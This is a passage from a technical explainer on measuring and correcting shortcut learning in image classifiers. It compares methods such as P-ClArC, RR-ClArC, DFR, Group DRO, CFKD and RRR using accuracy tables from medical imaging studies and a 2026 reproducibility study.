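| Worst-group accuracy | | 10 | 70 | 60 |

If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $n$ images and has accuracy $A_g$, the last three rows are

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,A_g , \qquad \frac14\sum_g A_g , \qquad \min_g A_g .$$

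The good correction lowers overall accuracy by 4.6 points, although it fixes most of the errors on malignant lesions with a plaster. That group gains 60 points but makes up only 1% of the images, so it adds 0.6 points to the overall figure. Benign lesions with a plaster lose 15 points and make up 40% of the images, which subtracts 6 points. Some benign lesions look malignant, and the original classifier got them right only because of the plaster. In a clinic where plasters were equally common on both kinds of lesion, the plaster would no longer help.

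The harmful correction also lowers overall accuracy, but it makes the classifier less accurate on images without a plaster, which suggests that it damaged valid features. Worst-group accuracy alone would hide this damage because it rises from 10% to 60%, while average-group accuracy falls slightly. Without results for each group, we can't tell whether the small loss of accuracy on Adience reflects damage to valid features.

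### Clean accuracy, poisoned accuracy and relevance

Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the artifact. In the example, it is 80.0% for the original classifier, 81.4% after the good correction and 66.8% after the harmful one. It measures damage to valid features but not whether the artifact still affects predictions. Some researchers also call a test set "clean" if they have added nothing to it, but real plasters in such a set can still raise the score.

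To measure poisoned accuracy, researchers must add the artifact to the pixels of every test image, since adding the CAV to the activations makes the test circular. A large gap between clean and poisoned accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the artifact, but a small gap can be misleading if one class is much larger than the other.

Suppose a pasted plaster has the same effect as a real one in the example. The original classifier then correctly classifies 99% of the 800 benign lesions and 10% of the 200 malignant ones, for a poisoned accuracy of 81.2%. After the good correction, the rates are 84% and 70%. Poisoned accuracy is still 81.2%, but the average of the two class accuracies rises from 54.5% to 77%. Poisoned accuracy is therefore much more informative when reported for each class.

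The same problem occurred in a network that Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues trained to recognise 23 heart conditions from electrocardiograms (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025). In half of the recordings with one condition, a thickened heart muscle, they replaced the first second of one channel with a constant signal. When they did this to every test recording, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of the recordings without one, up from 0%. The small drop is consistent with accuracy being averaged over all conditions, because a 43% error rate on one of 23 conditions lowers the average by about 2 points. P-ClArC reduced the false-positive rate to 2%, and RR-ClArC to 9%.

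The artifact's share of the relevance can help explain a change in accuracy, but it can also move in the opposite direction from the errors. In the electrocardiogram test, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalizes pixel gradients, lowered the false-positive rate from 43% to 32%, while the share of relevance on the altered second of the recording rose from 48% to 57%.

### A comparison with scarce data

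Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five correction methods in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. They wanted conditions closer to medical practice than those in most earlier comparisons, with few images, a very strong spurious correlation, and the same correlation in the validation data used to choose settings. Each of their five datasets has two classes and one Clever Hans feature:

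| Dataset | Task | Clever Hans feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or later stage? | Size of the follicle |

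Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, the Clever Hans feature appears in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, which leaves two groups with only 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, it appears in 50% of one class and 2% of the other, which leaves one group of that size. Follicles has 1,507 images in total, and its correlation between size and stage occurs naturally.

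The classifier for each dataset was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, and the version with the highest overall validation accuracy was kept. This favoured networks that relied on the shortcut. On symmetric Camelyon17, the chosen network reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation set but 55.3% on a test set with four equally large groups. On most datasets it also classified every training image in the small groups correctly, evidently by memorising them.

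Besides P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the study tests three other methods. One of them, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced DFR after finding that networks learn features of both the object and the background during ordinary training, so a new last layer can give the valid features more weight.

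Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains for the groups with the highest loss instead of the average loss. It updates the whole network on all groups but gives more weight to groups whose past losses were high. It also adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group. With $C=1$, that is 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. A strong penalty on large network weights makes it harder for the network to memorise the small groups.

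Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), uses a generative model to change an image just enough for the network to assign it to the other class. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If the network switches to "smiling" only because the watermark has become more opaque, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". Adding such images to the training data enlarges the small groups and weakens the spurious correlation.

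The next table shows average-group and worst-group test accuracy in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods used the true artifact labels, which CFKD doesn't need.

| Dataset | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
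| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
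| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across the nine datasets, average-group accuracy rose by a mean of 4 points with DFR, 7 with Group DRO, 11 with P-ClArC, 14 with RR-ClArC and 19 with CFKD. CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six datasets. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where its mean was 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC. CFKD came first on four datasets by this measure and RR-ClArC on three.

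Worst-group and average-group accuracy sometimes rank methods differently. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO has a higher worst-group accuracy than P-ClArC, but its average-group accuracy is 17 points lower. Delzer and Bender plotted the decision boundaries for this dataset and found that Group DRO had improved accuracy on the small groups partly by reducing it on the large ones. P-ClArC improved the small groups less evenly but didn't harm the large ones.

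On CelebA Blond, only CFKD raised average-group accuracy by more than 3 points. Eight images are unlikely to cover all the ways gender shows in a face, so a CAV estimated from them may miss much of the gender feature or include valid features.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD improved average-group accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender found CFKD's generated tissue images plausible but lacked the expertise to judge whether the images were medically correct, so they could not find out why the method had failed.

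### Labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true artifact labels with labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, after trying many settings and usually outlining the clusters by hand. They also knew which feature to look for, but a user often would not. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy tended to group the faces by background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the colour cast.

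The next table shows how average-group accuracy changed when SpRAy labels replaced the true ones.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
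| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 cases. Wrong labels explain some of this. In the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy labelled 30 of the people who weren't smiling as having an opaque watermark, but only 6 of them had one. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's accuracy rose by 7 points even though only about 3 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, so something other than the labels must account for most of that rise.

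Pahde and colleagues describe a way to improve poor artifact labels. They compute a CAV from a few images known to contain the artifact and rank all other images by their component along it. A person then checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the procedure repeats with a new CAV. Some top-ranked images that had been labeled clean contained rulers or pacemakers. The choice of layer also affects the ranking, which for pacemakers in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 at the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 but only 0.70 at the fourth. A CAV from very few images may rank less well, so this procedure might not have fixed the labels in the reproducibility study.

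### Choosing settings with two images per group

Each correction method has settings, such as the layer used for the CAV or the strength of a penalty. For the methods that use artifact labels, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average-group accuracy on the validation data. With two images in a group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

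When a small group has only two validation images, it is easy to choose a poor setting by luck. A setting that classifies 30% of the group correctly in general has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If someone tries 20 such settings and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%. A good setting with 90% accuracy has a 19% chance of getting at least one image wrong, so a poor setting can easily score higher.

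Similar settings produce similar errors, which makes lucky results less frequent but also means that two unusual images can skew the whole search. Estimating an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 5 points would take about 84 images in the group.

Several results in the study show this effect. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, the projection worked best on the test data after layer 6, but on the validation data after layer 1. On Follicles, an SVM's CAV did best on the validation data and gave a test accuracy of 76.6%, while a pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares, three settings tied for the highest validation accuracy, and the 79.6% in the results is the average of their test accuracies.

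On the symmetric Smiling data, validation with SpRAy labels selected an RR-ClArC network with a test accuracy of 57.0%. The network ranked twelfth in that validation would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. The CAV was therefore good enough despite the poor labels, and the main problem was the mislabelled validation images.

Chance affects a method's results less when the method has fewer settings to tune. Delzer and Bender tuned only the weight penalty for Group DRO and suggest that this helped make its results more consistent. DFR needed no tuning beyond the settings of ordinary training.

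If someone can add the artifact to images realistically, they can add it to all 200 validation images instead of relying on two real examples. This would work for a watermark or a timestamp but is much harder for gender or follicle size.

CFKD does not need groups in validation. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes feedback accuracy, the share of generated images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. The metric rises as the network's decisions match the teacher's more closely, so a poor teacher makes it unreliable.

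### How far to trust the lead of CFKD

Bender was the lead author of the original CFKD paper, and both Delzer and Bender co-wrote the 2025 paper on the method, so the reproducibility study is not an independent test of CFKD. It is closer to an independent test of ClArC, although Christopher Anders, who led the work on ClArC, also co-wrote the original CFKD paper. The study's code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

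The choice of teacher matters more. In the 2023 version, a person could judge the generated images by clicking buttons on a web page. Delzer and Bender instead used a second network, called an oracle, trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. CFKD thus benefited indirectly from balanced training data that the other methods never received. The oracle stands in for a human expert, who might well judge the images as accurately but would need much more time. Delzer and Bender generated four images for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Checking all of them by hand could take longer than labeling the 1,000 original images for artifacts.

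DFR, by contrast, had no extra data. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen before. Delzer and Bender considered this unfair to the other methods, so on most datasets they used 32 of the original training images, 8 from each group. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, 81.6% of which the network initially classified correctly, and average-group accuracy rose by 10 points. DFR's weak results elsewhere are therefore due more to the lack of suitable data than to the method.

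Retraining only the last layer may also be too restrictive. Delzer and Bender suggest that simple features, such as the brightness of a square, are easier to separate in earlier layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends DFR to features from all layers, but Delzer and Bender did not include this version in their study.

Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start and here had to correct one that had already memorised the small groups. Delzer and Bender gave P-ClArC more help than it has in its original form, by fine-tuning the later layers for up to 25 passes through the data after inserting the projection. P-ClArC's gain on every dataset therefore does not show that projection works without retraining.

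The study leaves out A-ClArC because it is conceptually close to P-ClArC, and R-ClArC because it appeared too recently. Like CFKD, A-ClArC gives the network training examples that break the spurious correlation, so including it would have shown whether CFKD's advantage comes from adding such examples or from generating them as images.

CFKD still has advantages in this setting. It needs no artifact labels, it created images the small groups lacked, and it did well after one round with mostly default settings. Its 15-point lead over RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares is probably too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain because the study tested one architecture and gives no error ranges, and three wrong labels coincided with a 7-point change. CFKD also took the most computing time, whereas fine-tuning with P-ClArC typically took one or two minutes.

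### Larger medical datasets and transformers

Pahde and colleagues tested corrections on three much larger medical datasets, adding an artifact to only one class in each. In ISIC 2019 (25,331 images), they put a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, on 20% of the melanomas. In HyperKvasir (10,662 images from inside the digestive tract), they put a timestamp on 10% of the images that showed disease. In CheXpert (28,878 chest X-rays), they brightened 10% of the images with an enlarged heart. The study used real plasters, rulers and pacemakers only to test methods for finding and locating artifacts, so it doesn't show how removing these real artifacts affects accuracy.

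The next table gives clean and poisoned accuracy in per cent. RRR has no results for brightness, which covers the whole image.

| Network | Artifact | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC | RR-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Circle | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 | 82 / 64 | 82 / 73 |
| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 95 | 97 / 96 |
| VGG-16 | Brightness | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 | 83 / 82 | – |
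| ResNet-50 | Circle | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 86 / 76 | 84 / 51 |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 96 | 97 / 82 |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 79 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Circle | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 | 77 / 59 |
| ViT-B/16 | Timestamp | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 |
| ViT-B/16 | Brightness | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 | – |

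On the two convolutional networks, RR-ClArC had higher poisoned accuracy than P-ClArC in all six tests, by 3 to 17 points. This agrees with the reproducibility study, where RR-ClArC had higher average-group accuracy on eight of nine datasets. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the researchers had reason to favor different methods. Pahde helped develop RR-ClArC, and Bender helped develop CFKD.

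P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy in all six tests on convolutional networks, although Pahde and colleagues write that all the corrections kept it high. On VGG-16 with the circle, P-ClArC more than halved clean accuracy, and the corrected network did better on poisoned images than on clean ones. A projection that worked as intended would give both versions of an image the same activations and therefore the same prediction. The reproducibility study found no comparable harm, probably in part because its networks could adapt to the projection during fine-tuning.

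R-ClArC kept clean accuracy within 1 point of the original and did about as well as P-ClArC on poisoned images. Bareeva and colleagues had a worse result on ISIC, where the detector learned from real reflections and missed many pasted ones. In the R-ClArC experiment, the researchers inserted the artifacts into the training and test images in the same way, so if the artifact's presence triggered the correction, detecting it was much easier than it would be in a clinic.

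The best method also depended on the network. Against the circle, RRR did better than RR-ClArC on VGG-16 but much worse on ResNet-50. Pahde and colleagues also generated the RRR masks automatically from CAV heatmaps. These masks gave the same poisoned accuracy as exact ones on VGG-16 (73%), but lowered it from 51% to 43% on ResNet-50.

On the vision transformer, none of the ClArC methods raised poisoned accuracy by more than 7 points, even though the network relied heavily on the artifacts. When every X-ray was brighter, the original transformer wrongly diagnosed an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients without one. RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the CAV to zero for all three artifacts, so the artifacts must have affected the output through other directions.

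At the transformer's last layer, a CAV separated images with and without each artifact with an AUC of at least 0.97, so detection was not the difficulty. As in the example with the tilted direction, a CAV that detects an artifact well can still be poor at removing it.

Methods that work on the image itself did better on transformers. RRR raised poisoned accuracy from 27% to 59% for the circle and from 42% to 54% for the timestamp. Kuhn and colleagues also saw large gains with the same architecture when they deleted the affected patches, though for other artifacts. Deleting patches would not work for the brightened X-rays, because the artifact is in every patch.
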